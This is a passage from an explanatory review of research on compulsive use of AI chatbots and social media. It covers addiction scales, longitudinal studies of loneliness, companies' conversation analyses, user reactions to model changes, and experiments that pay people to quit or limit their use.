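The reports of conflict and relapse are harder to explain away, because they describe neglected schoolwork and failed attempts to quit. Only 45 of the 334 entries mentioned relapse, so at most 45 could have described both symptoms, though people may have left things out of a short post. The study can't show how common such symptoms are, because the researchers looked for people who wrote about addiction.

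It does suggest that different users may need different help. Among people who had tried simply to stop or cut down, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. Of the 19 role-players who took up a substitute, such as writing stories or a new hobby, 18 said it had helped. Seeking human company helped all four of the companionship users who mentioned it and none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are tiny, and people whose remedy worked may be more likely to recommend it.

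In written answers, the young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues associated dependence with turning to a chatbot constantly, using it to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions or emotional life to it. One had relied on AI to pass a maths class. Another felt unable to make a decision without consulting a chatbot. Some doubted whether they still had the skills their work appeared to show.

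Anderson and Wood found a similar gap between feeling dependent and scoring as dependent, but they trusted the scale and inferred that Instagram users overestimate their addiction, whereas Milton and colleagues trusted the users and inferred that the scales were inadequate. The gap alone can't show which inference is right, because people's sense of dependence and their scores both come from their own answers. An independent check would help, such as a clinical interview or a record of what happens when people try to cut down.

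### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Some psychologists think researchers have been too quick to extend the idea of addiction to chatbots. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, note that at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction already existed, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Researchers who build a scale this way assume that heavy chatbot use resembles drug use, then measure the resemblance. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that studies of chatbots hadn't supplied it. They see a pattern of new technologies setting off moral panics, and warn that the addiction label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

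Some of the scales may also confuse emotional with functional dependence, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026. A programmer whose chatbot fails an hour before a deadline will be anxious, and so will someone who has lost a chatbot that was their only confidant. Both would get the same score on a question about feeling uneasy without AI.

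In a 2026 review in the journal Addictive Behaviors Reports, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo compared strict definitions of attachment and addiction with what 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots had measured, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In psychology, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and suffers when separated from them. Fondness or frequent use alone does not qualify. Addiction involves losing control, letting the activity crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm, rather than just seeking comfort.

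Impram, Szabo and colleagues concluded that the 12 studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. They found a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to disorder. In one study, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness, but 90% also felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. A scale that treated emotional reliance as a symptom could count some of that support as illness.

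The review has its own weaknesses. The team's original search records hadn't survived, so they reconstructed and rechecked their set of studies, which they don't claim is exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies were preprints, and the review covered work only up to 2025. A failure to establish addiction in so few studies is weak evidence that it doesn't occur.

On the other side, Shen and colleagues accept that researchers shouldn't turn everyday behaviour into illness, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm. Rincón makes a similar point about social media, saying that clinicians are seeing very serious cases, including children who are failing at school, without a diagnosis to give them. She adds that patients usually come in about another problem, such as anxiety, depression or substance use, and rarely about an Instagram addiction. The compulsive use emerges later, which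 makes it hard to tell which problem caused the other.

After the chatbot Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on one forum expressed grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal. But people also grieve when a friend moves away, so such reactions alone may not indicate compulsive use. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes testing whether a person's inability to adapt to such a change predicts lasting distress or interference with daily life. It presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.

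The two sides disagree less about who needs help than about what to call the problem. Both look mainly for loss of control and harm, and both would say that someone who keeps failing to quit while their schoolwork collapses needs help. But researchers who replace "addiction" with "problematic use" would still have to show that people's control is impaired and that the chatbot, rather than an earlier illness or loneliness, is causing the harm.

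### What users can say about design

Many of the Reddit users blamed particular features. Role-players most often pointed to customisation, which let them shape a character or scene exactly as they wanted, and some mentioned being able to run several conversations at once. Companionship users blamed the chatbots' constant agreement and praise. One user objected to a message that Character.AI, a role-play and companion service, showed people who tried to delete their accounts. The message warned that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared".

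In the survey by Milton and colleagues, validation of users' thoughts and feelings was the only one of 15 design features that clearly separated dependent users from the rest. Dependent users said it somewhat increased their use, while the others reported almost no effect. The researchers counted only differences larger than 0.7 standard deviations, so other features may have had smaller effects. The result fits the worry that sycophancy keeps people coming back. It would also fit if insecure people both used chatbots more and valued reassurance more, in which case a blunter chatbot might not reduce their use.

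Users know what they felt and which features they noticed, but they can't know how they would have behaved with a different version of the product. They also can't see ranking weights, or which of several candidate models a company chose to release, so they will report visible causes more readily than hidden ones. A feature that prolongs use needn't come from engagement optimisation, since a company that wanted only to be helpful would still offer fast answers and let people customise their characters.

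The account-deletion message is different because it made leaving feel like a loss and did nothing to help the user leave. Anyone who saw it could verify that Character.AI used it. To find out how many people stayed because of it, a researcher would need to compare users who saw it with similar users who didn't.

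## Long-term surveys and usage records

Researchers question the same people repeatedly to find out whether heavy chatbot use comes before or after loneliness. Suppose two women are equally lonely in January, and one talks to a chatbot far more than the other. If the heavier user is lonelier by May, her heavier use came before the difference in loneliness.

Statisticians make many such comparisons at once with a cross-lagged panel model. In its simplest form, where $L_t$ is a person's loneliness at survey $t$ and $C_t$ is their chatbot use,

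$$L_{t+1} = a\,L_t + b\,C_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = c\,C_t + d\,L_t$$

Here $a$ and $c$ reflect how much loneliness and chatbot use persist from one survey to the next. If $b$ is positive, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than others who started out equally lonely. If $d$ is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more, and both patterns can hold at once.

This simple model can make a lasting difference between people look like a change within them. For example, a shy man may have been lonelier than his neighbour, and online more often, for years. The random-intercept version therefore gives each person a baseline and tests whether people are lonelier than usual after using a chatbot more than usual. Even then, the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Someone who loses their job in March may turn to a chatbot within days but become isolated only over the summer, in which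 case the job loss caused both, even though the chatbot use came before the isolation.

### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

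The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months later. Isolation also predicted later use, which suggests that the two reinforce each other. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in connection.

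It is hard to say which result to believe, because an answer to a single question can swing with a person's mood and a broader, more stable measure can miss a small change. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They checked one alternative explanation, that upheavals such as a break-up or a house move lead people to use chatbots more, and found that these events weren't followed by heavier use. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

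In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. Support one standard deviation higher predicted a drop of 0.92 points on a loneliness scale that runs from 8 to 32. Between the first and second surveys, however, the link was not statistically significant.

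Feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about social situations in both intervals (β = 0.16 for each), and anxious students later became lonelier. A chatbot could plausibly comfort a student tonight while giving them less reason to practise talking to classmates. But Hu didn't measure how often students met other people, and socially anxious students may simply prefer a listener who can't judge them.

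The students who most needed help appeared to get the least from chatbots. Feeling supported by AI predicted lower loneliness among students who already had strong support from family and friends (β = −0.29), but almost no change among those with little support (β = −0.02).

Hu's findings need caution despite the large sample. The random-intercept model did not produce a stable solution, so the results may partly reflect lasting differences between students. Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The share of students above the screening threshold for depression rose from 55% to 73% between the second and third surveys, but their average depression score rose only from 12.39 to 12.45.

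*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of the companion chatbot Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to still do so a year later, and also to confide in it more and use it more for company. Those who kept up this kind of use had slightly lower well-being, after adjusting for their initial well-being. The effect was tiny. Initial use that was one standard deviation (SD) more intense predicted well-being only 0.03 SD lower a year later through this continued use, and early use had no significant direct link to later well-being.

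Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link to lost time with other people. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others felt worse. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so for this step the study provides no better evidence than a one-off questionnaire. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, even though the chatbot didn't cause the loss of contact.

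Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return for the follow-up, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Of the 439 who did, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using the chatbot within a year. This counts against the idea that most users of companion chatbots can't stop using them, although people who had used it more intensively were more likely to continue.

### Screen time and compulsive use in childhood

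The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, the largest long-term study of adolescent health and brain development in the United States, recruited nearly 12,000 children aged 9 and 10 from 2016 to 2018 and has questioned them regularly since. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used data from 4,285 of them. The children answered questions about compulsive use of social media, phones and video games in the second, third and fourth years of follow-up, and the researchers grouped those whose scores followed similar patterns over time.

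For social media they found three paths. Most children scored low throughout, while 31% had rising scores and 10% had high ones, according to technosapiens and Goodwin, in *Screen "addiction" and mental health*. About 5% of all the children showed suicidal behaviour, which ranged from preparations to attempts. The risk was more than twice as high in the rising and high groups as in the low group:

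| Compulsive use of social media | Share of children | Risk relative to the low group | Approximate share with suicidal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59% | 1 | 3% |
| Rising | 31% | 2.14 | 7% |
| High | 10% | 2.39 | 8% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the overall rate of 5.1% and does not include the researchers' adjustments for other differences between the children. A doubled risk is serious when the outcome is a suicide attempt, but more than nine in ten children in the high group showed no such behaviour.

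Total screen time, by contrast, predicted none of the outcomes. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*, a press release about the study, concluded that prevention should focus on addictive use. Some of the contrast may come from how and when the researchers measured screen time and compulsive use. They measured screen time at the start of the study, when the children were about ten, and compulsive use over the following years, much closer to the outcomes.

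*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) reports that average time on social media in the same cohort rose from about 7 minutes a day at the start to 73 minutes three years later. A child's use at the start, at around age ten, was only weakly correlated with their use three years later (r = 0.24).

The questions also favour compulsive use as a predictor. One asks children whether they use social media to forget about their problems, and a child without problems is unlikely to say yes. Others ask about distress and harm to schoolwork. A depressed child could score higher on such questions than a happy child who spent just as long on the same app.

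Nagata and colleagues measured time on social media every year in 11,876 children from the cohort and, using the random-intercept model, did find a link with later depressive symptoms. The link was not significant in the first year. In the later years, children who spent more time on social media than was usual for them had more depressive symptoms a year later (β = 0.07 and then 0.09), effects the researchers class as medium-sized for this type of model. More depressive symptoms did not predict more social media use. The children reported their own use and their parents reported the symptoms, so a gloomy child's answers could not have created the link alone.

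Earlier studies using the same type of model disagree. According to Nagata and colleagues, an Australian study found that neither time on social media nor depression predicted the other, while a Dutch study found that problematic use preceded worse mental health but the amount of use didn't. The safest reading is that the time children spend may matter, but difficulty controlling it is a stronger warning sign.

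Compulsive screen use can be a warning sign of mental health problems without causing them. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use* that poor self-control could lead to both. Lisa Henderson, a psychologist at York, pointed out that the study hadn't tested whether troubled children turn to screens. This gap is serious because the researchers used compulsive-use scores from the fourth year to define the groups and assessed suicidal behaviour in that same year, so the study did not clearly establish which came first, even though it followed the children for years.

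A newer panel study, *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms* (Remondi, La Tona and colleagues, 2026), did test both directions. It surveyed 1,562 Italian teenagers three times over a year, using the Bergen scale to measure compulsive use. When teenagers scored higher than usual for them, they had more symptoms such as anxiety and unhappiness six months later (β = 0.16). When their symptoms rose, their compulsive use was higher six months later (β = 0.18). Parents who see only part of this loop may blame the phone for a problem that began elsewhere, or overlook what the phone adds to it.

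Rises in symptoms tended to last from one survey to the next, but rises in compulsive use did not reliably last, so a bout of compulsive use may pass within months for many teenagers. The study can't show whether a different feed would have prevented it, because the researchers measured how the teenagers felt about social media in general, not what any app showed them.

### What the companies' own records contain

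Panel surveys rely on people to remember and report their use, but companies that run chatbots have records of the actual conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations without any person reading them. A language model answered a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether the chatbot had used a pet name. The researchers stored only the answers.

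Researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk with the chatbot aloud, with "power users" of that mode. Power users were people who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Their conversations contained more signs of loneliness, dependence and affection, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs.

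The gap between power users and the comparison group was much smaller when OpenAI surveyed users directly. Of the 4,076 respondents, 1,743 were power users and 2,333 came from the comparison group. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of respondents in either group held these views.

The survey missed some users, however. It was an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so people who used only the phone app never saw it, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The comparison between groups also does not establish what caused the differences. In an accompanying four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*) detected no significant effects of the chatbot styles and conversation topics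 they assigned.

Anthropic has searched its own records for patterns that could leave people less in charge of their own beliefs and choices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The risk varied by subject and was low in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

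Even low rates produce many cases on a popular service. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving a severely vulnerable user and 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. Estimating how many people are involved requires a guess about how these conversations are distributed among users.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. For illustration, if each of them had ten conversations a week and Anthropic's rate of one in 300 applied, there would be 40 million vulnerable conversations a week. These would involve about 4 million people if the same people were vulnerable in every conversation they had, and nearly 40 million if the conversations were scattered at random among all users. Neither number is an estimate of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, because the ten conversations are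 an assumption and Anthropic's users may differ from OpenAI's.

A user can be vulnerable without being harmed. Someone who talks to Claude on the night after a funeral is vulnerable because of the funeral, and the conversation may help. *Who's in Charge?* treats vulnerability as a factor that makes harm more likely, and reports that harm appeared to have happened in fewer conversations than had the potential for it.

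Both companies also chose which conversations to study, wrote the definitions and decided what to publish. A transcript can show that someone asked a chatbot to make a decision for them, but not whether they lost their job or stopped seeing their friends afterwards. To link these records to engagement optimisation, a company would have to compare versions of its chatbot that it had trained or selected differently, and track what happened to users outside their chats.

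### When a companion changes or disappears

When a company changes a chatbot for everyone at once, the reactions show how much it meant to some users. After Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in 2023, users described the change as the death of their companion, according to research reviewed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). They grieved, and they also felt betrayed because the company had altered what they regarded as a relationship without giving them a say.

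A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o a few months earlier. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users called the newer model "cold" and "robotic", and that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI then announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o in February 2026, and users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o.

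*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments on the August model change. Some users were plainly grieving. One Japanese user said the old model had been "like a friend of my heart" and that they had cried all morning. But another user complained that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself, the kind of complaint people make about any disappointing software update.

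The campaign included both kinds of complaint. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts roughly 57,000 posts by theme. Posts about people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI together made up 30%. The experiences included companionship and the loss of a relationship, but also creative work and practical help. Other posts were about how much notice OpenAI had given, or whether users should have a right to keep a model. People who didn't mind moving to GPT-5 had little reason to post, so these counts can't show how common grief was among GPT-4o's users.

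*Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets the reaction as grief caused by attachment rather than a considered judgement that the new model was less capable. But as with Replika, grief alone doesn't show whether users were attached, dependent or both.

A better clue is which replacements people will accept. A smoker whose usual brand disappears will generally smoke another, but a new husband doesn't replace the one a widow has lost. Many #keep4o users rejected GPT-5 even though it was available at any hour and could talk about the same things. This suggests they were attached to a particular character and didn't just need a chatbot. But they may instead have missed GPT-4o's warmth and praise, much as a drinker might reject alcohol-free beer. Researchers could test this by offering them a different model that was equally warm and seeing whether they still wanted GPT-4o.

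In the survey by Phang and colleagues, power users expected only slightly more distress than other users if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed. The gap should probably have been wider if such distress came mainly from compulsive use, although the survey asked about changes in general and not about losing a companion.

Attachment and dependence can also occur in the same person. Two people might both cry when a company changes their chatbot. One has been talking to it for half an hour most evenings, sees friends at weekends, and feels better within a fortnight. The other has tried several times to stop, has lost touch with her friends, and spends the following month trying to recreate the old character. Both are attached, but only the second shows signs of dependence, most of which were present before the change.

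Even ordinary attachment can give a company a reason to avoid changes that would be good for its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who regards attachment to a chatbot as a safety concern in itself, because users may fight to keep a model that its developer wants to retire. If a company trains a model to be less flattering and its most devoted customers threaten to leave, the old version will look better on measures of engagement. But abruptly withdrawing a companion chatbot also hurts people who grew fond of it without using it compulsively.

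## Experiments and laws that reduce people's use

Surveys and usage records can show that heavy users are unhappier, but not what would happen if they stopped. Deactivation experiments test this directly. Researchers recruit people willing to give up a platform, pay a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate their accounts for a few weeks, and compare that group's mood with that of the other recruits. Because the group is chosen at random, a difference in mood at the end probably comes from quitting.

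Random assignment makes a difference to the results. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) also analysed their data as if they had run an ordinary survey, comparing different people and following the same people over time. These estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

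### Paying people to quit Facebook and Instagram

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists ran an early version of the experiment in 2018, before the American midterm elections. Facebook users who left the site for four weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who stayed. The result is based on 1,637 people, too few to learn much about particular groups such as young women.

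In 2020 Allcott and Gentzkow worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a much larger experiment. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Meta employees were among the researchers, but the outside academics worked unpaid and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

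Some people took the offer and then logged back in. On a typical day, 15–20% of the six-week group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up the difference in mood:

$$\text{effect of quitting} = \frac{\text{difference in mood between the groups}}{\text{share of normal use that the offer removed}}$$

The outcome was an index of how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. For Facebook, the offer cut normal use by about 87%, measured in days, so a difference of roughly 0.052 SD between the groups implies an effect of 0.060 SD for someone who quits completely. For Instagram, the effect was 0.041 SD. That result would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016), but it missed the researchers' threshold after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political.

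Both effects are small. Quitting Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the average change on each question is equivalent to 38 in every 1,000 people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments, such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Quitting Facebook achieved about 22% of that improvement and quitting Instagram about 15%.

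Quitting Instagram seemed to help women aged 18 to 24 most. They improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. Among Facebook users, people over 35 gained most from quitting. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Those who did were willing to give up a platform for $25 a week, so the sample excludes anyone who would have needed much more. The most attached users may therefore be missing, and they could have gained more than the others from quitting or found it more painful.

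### What quitters did with the time

Phone logs from a subset of participants showed that people who quit Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total phone use fell by only about 9 minutes. The logs also showed that people who quit Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and spent essentially all of it on other apps. In the 2018 study, where people reported their own time use, they seemed to spend much more of the freed time offline.

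The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing more than with time offline. If several feeds do similar harm, swapping one for another will barely change people's mood, so the experiment will show a small effect even if the feeds together have a large one.

Students seem to adapt in the same way. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) tracked students over three quarters of an academic year and limited half of them to 10 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Those students switched to instant messaging and spent as much time on their devices as before. Their well-being did not change significantly, even though they had moved away from one kind of engagement optimisation, since messaging apps don't usually rank a feed.

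### Testing for habit and for self-control

People can be slightly happier without an app even if they used it exactly as much as they intended. The smartphone trial behind the habit model in *Digital Addiction*, by Allcott and colleagues, tested whether people use apps more than they would choose to. The roughly 2,000 participants installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

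To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. The group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. People would have gone straight back to their old level if using the apps one week had no effect on wanting them the next, so the continued reduction is evidence of habit, though not of harm.

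To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override it immediately. People who always stop when they mean to wouldn't need such a tool. Yet 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept them until the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool.

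The surveys had walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal screen time. Most phones already offer limits, but few people use them, partly because the option is deep in a settings menu, as Allcott and colleagues note in a 2026 policy brief. The limits on Apple and Google phones are also easy to dismiss. The experiment also randomly varied whether participants could extend a limit at once, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. A short wait might be enough if the temptation passes quickly, and it would still let someone open a map in an emergency.

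The estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use comes from a model that combines the two tests. Limits directly reduce use by 22 minutes a day. In the model, lower use then weakens the habit, which lowers use further, until it settles 48 minutes a day below where it started. Those 48 minutes are the 31% of use that people would not have chosen in advance.

The 22-minute figure comes from the experiment, while the 48-minute figure is a projection. If habit magnified the effect of the limits, the gap between the groups should have widened over the 12 weeks, but it narrowed slightly. Allcott and colleagues think some participants may have lost motivation. That is plausible, but the experiment still never showed the full drop that the model predicts. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the limits eliminated people's self-control problems. If the limits removed only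 some of these problems, the true share would be higher than 31%.

People also vary widely around the average. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change the time they spent on their phones at all. A law that capped everyone's use would annoy many of these people without helping them.

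Using the apps less had modest effects on well-being, similar to those of quitting a platform:

| What people gave up | For how long | Change in mood or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2018) | 4 weeks | +0.09 SD |
| Facebook (2020) | 5 weeks longer than the control group | +0.06 SD |
| Instagram (2020) | 5 weeks longer than the control group | +0.04 SD |
| 39% of time on the six apps, for payment | 3 weeks | +0.09 SD |
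| About 16% of time on the six apps, using limits | Up to 6 weeks before the survey | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The indexes differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. In the smartphone trial, most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Participants did report losing less sleep to their phones and finding them easier to put down. For most of them, the benefit seems closer to easing a bad habit than to recovering from an illness.

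### Blocking the internet on phones

A more drastic cut in use had larger effects. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still make calls, send texts and use their laptops. One group started immediately, and the other served as the control group for two weeks before starting.

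In the group that started immediately, phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Participants in this group improved in well-being, mental health and performance on an attention test, which required them to press a key for pictures of cities but not mountains. The waiting group did not change significantly until its own block began, and then it improved by similar amounts.

Castelo and colleagues report effects of 0.45 for well-being and 0.56 for mental health. These are seven to nine times the effect of quitting Facebook, partly because the studies calculated their effects differently. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes, while the Facebook study used the standard deviation of their scores. Most people's scores are fairly stable, so changes vary less than scores do, and dividing by their standard deviation makes the same improvement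 look bigger. In the original units, well-being rose by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.09 points in the waiting group. The difference of 0.31 points is roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of scores, which is still about four times the Facebook effect.

The researchers also point out that the improvement in depression was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, though they warn that the people and treatments differ. Drug trials compare a pill with a placebo that looks the same. Blocking the internet has no such placebo, so participants knew when they were doing it and may have guessed that they were supposed to feel better. At the start, 83% of them had said they were motivated to use their phones less. The attention test is harder to influence than a mood questionnaire, but someone who expects to do better may also try harder.

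Only 119 of the 467 people kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main analysis included those who gave up, as long as they answered all the surveys, so the benefit didn't depend on selecting the most disciplined people. But if three-quarters of mostly willing volunteers can't keep the block on for two weeks, it won't work for the general public.

During the block, people spent more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors, and slept slightly longer. This may be why the effect was larger than that of quitting Instagram, since people who quit Instagram mostly moved to other apps. The block removed email, maps and news sites as well as feeds, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to engagement optimisation.

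### Why reviews of abstinence disagree

Many smaller trials have tested breaks from social media, and reviews of them have reached different conclusions. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* combines randomised trials and reaches the conclusion in its title. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a 2023 review, found improvement in only 9 of 23 studies. Therapy-based programmes helped in 5 of 6 studies, while simply restricting or giving up social media seemed to help less. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier research on breaks as mixed.

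The reviewers disagree partly because they count different outcomes. Even in the less favourable 2023 review, seven of the ten studies that measured depression found an improvement, so a reviewer who looks only at depression will be more optimistic than one who also counts life satisfaction or loneliness. The 2023 reviewers rated 22 of the 23 studies they covered as low quality, mainly because of how the studies recruited participants and because participants knew which group they were in.

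Allcott and colleagues collected seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140, but trials that small can differ widely by chance. The weighted average was 0.11 SD, and the estimate from the much larger 2020 experiment was about half that or less. The best estimate is a small average benefit, with a good chance that some people gain nothing.

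### Whether quitting causes withdrawal

If feeds are addictive in the way nicotine is, people should feel worse for a while after they stop using them, and some do. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* summarises an earlier review that found more craving and boredom during breaks, but also higher life satisfaction and less stress. In an experiment by Vally and D'Souza, people who gave up social media felt lonelier and had lower well-being.

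Loneliness during a break is not necessarily a withdrawal symptom. A student who leaves the app where her friends make plans will miss some of those plans and stay lonely for as long as she is away, whereas withdrawal should peak early and then fade. *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone* describes an initial phase of craving in people who cut their phone use by an hour a day for two weeks. Adding half an hour of daily exercise seemed to ease the symptoms.

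The trial by Castelo and colleagues found little sign of such a dip. They texted participants four times a week, asking them to rate how they felt from 1 to 10. The blocking group averaged 6.6 and the waiting group 6.0, and the blocking group felt steadily better over the two weeks. But people who felt awful could switch the block off, so a few bad cases may not show in the average. The 2020 deactivation experiment can't show whether there was a dip either, because its control group also quit for the first week, when withdrawal would probably have been strongest, and the final survey came weeks later.

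Craving of this kind seems mild and brief for most people, and it may be easier to avoid by cutting down than by quitting. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which people who used their phones for an hour less each day had larger and more lasting improvements four months later than people who gave them up entirely.

### When people would rather everyone left

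A deactivation experiment removes one person from a platform and leaves her friends on it. Suppose a student who uses Instagram every day would want $40 to leave it for a month while her friends stay, because she would miss their news and jokes. If they all left together, she would have nothing to miss, and she might pay $10 for that to happen.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a collective trap among real social media users, in which each person has a good reason to stay but many would prefer that nobody did. Some would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave at once. As Allcott and colleagues recount, users appeared to benefit from social media when Bursztyn's team considered each person's access in isolation, but the total turned negative once the team included the harm that users do to people who stay off it.

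Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that individual platforms give their American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value. Researchers often obtain such values by asking people how much they would need to be paid to quit alone. Collective traps undermine this method because people may ask for money partly to make up for being left out. If a student asks for $40 for this reason, the calculation counts her fear of missing out as a benefit of the app.

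A collective trap can also make habits worse. If one person's excessive posting draws in friends, who then form habits of their own, self-control problems spread to people who didn't have them before. The 31% estimate doesn't include this effect. But a collective trap can exist without engagement optimisation, since people could feel stuck on a plain messaging service that everybody else used.

Families who sign an American pledge called Wait Until 8th promise not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school year have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone. More than 145,000 families have joined.

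### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened to American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, which created a natural experiment on whole communities. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that were still waiting. This allowed them to subtract any decline that was happening at both groups of colleges. The comparison would be misleading only if something else had been harming students at the same colleges when Facebook arrived.

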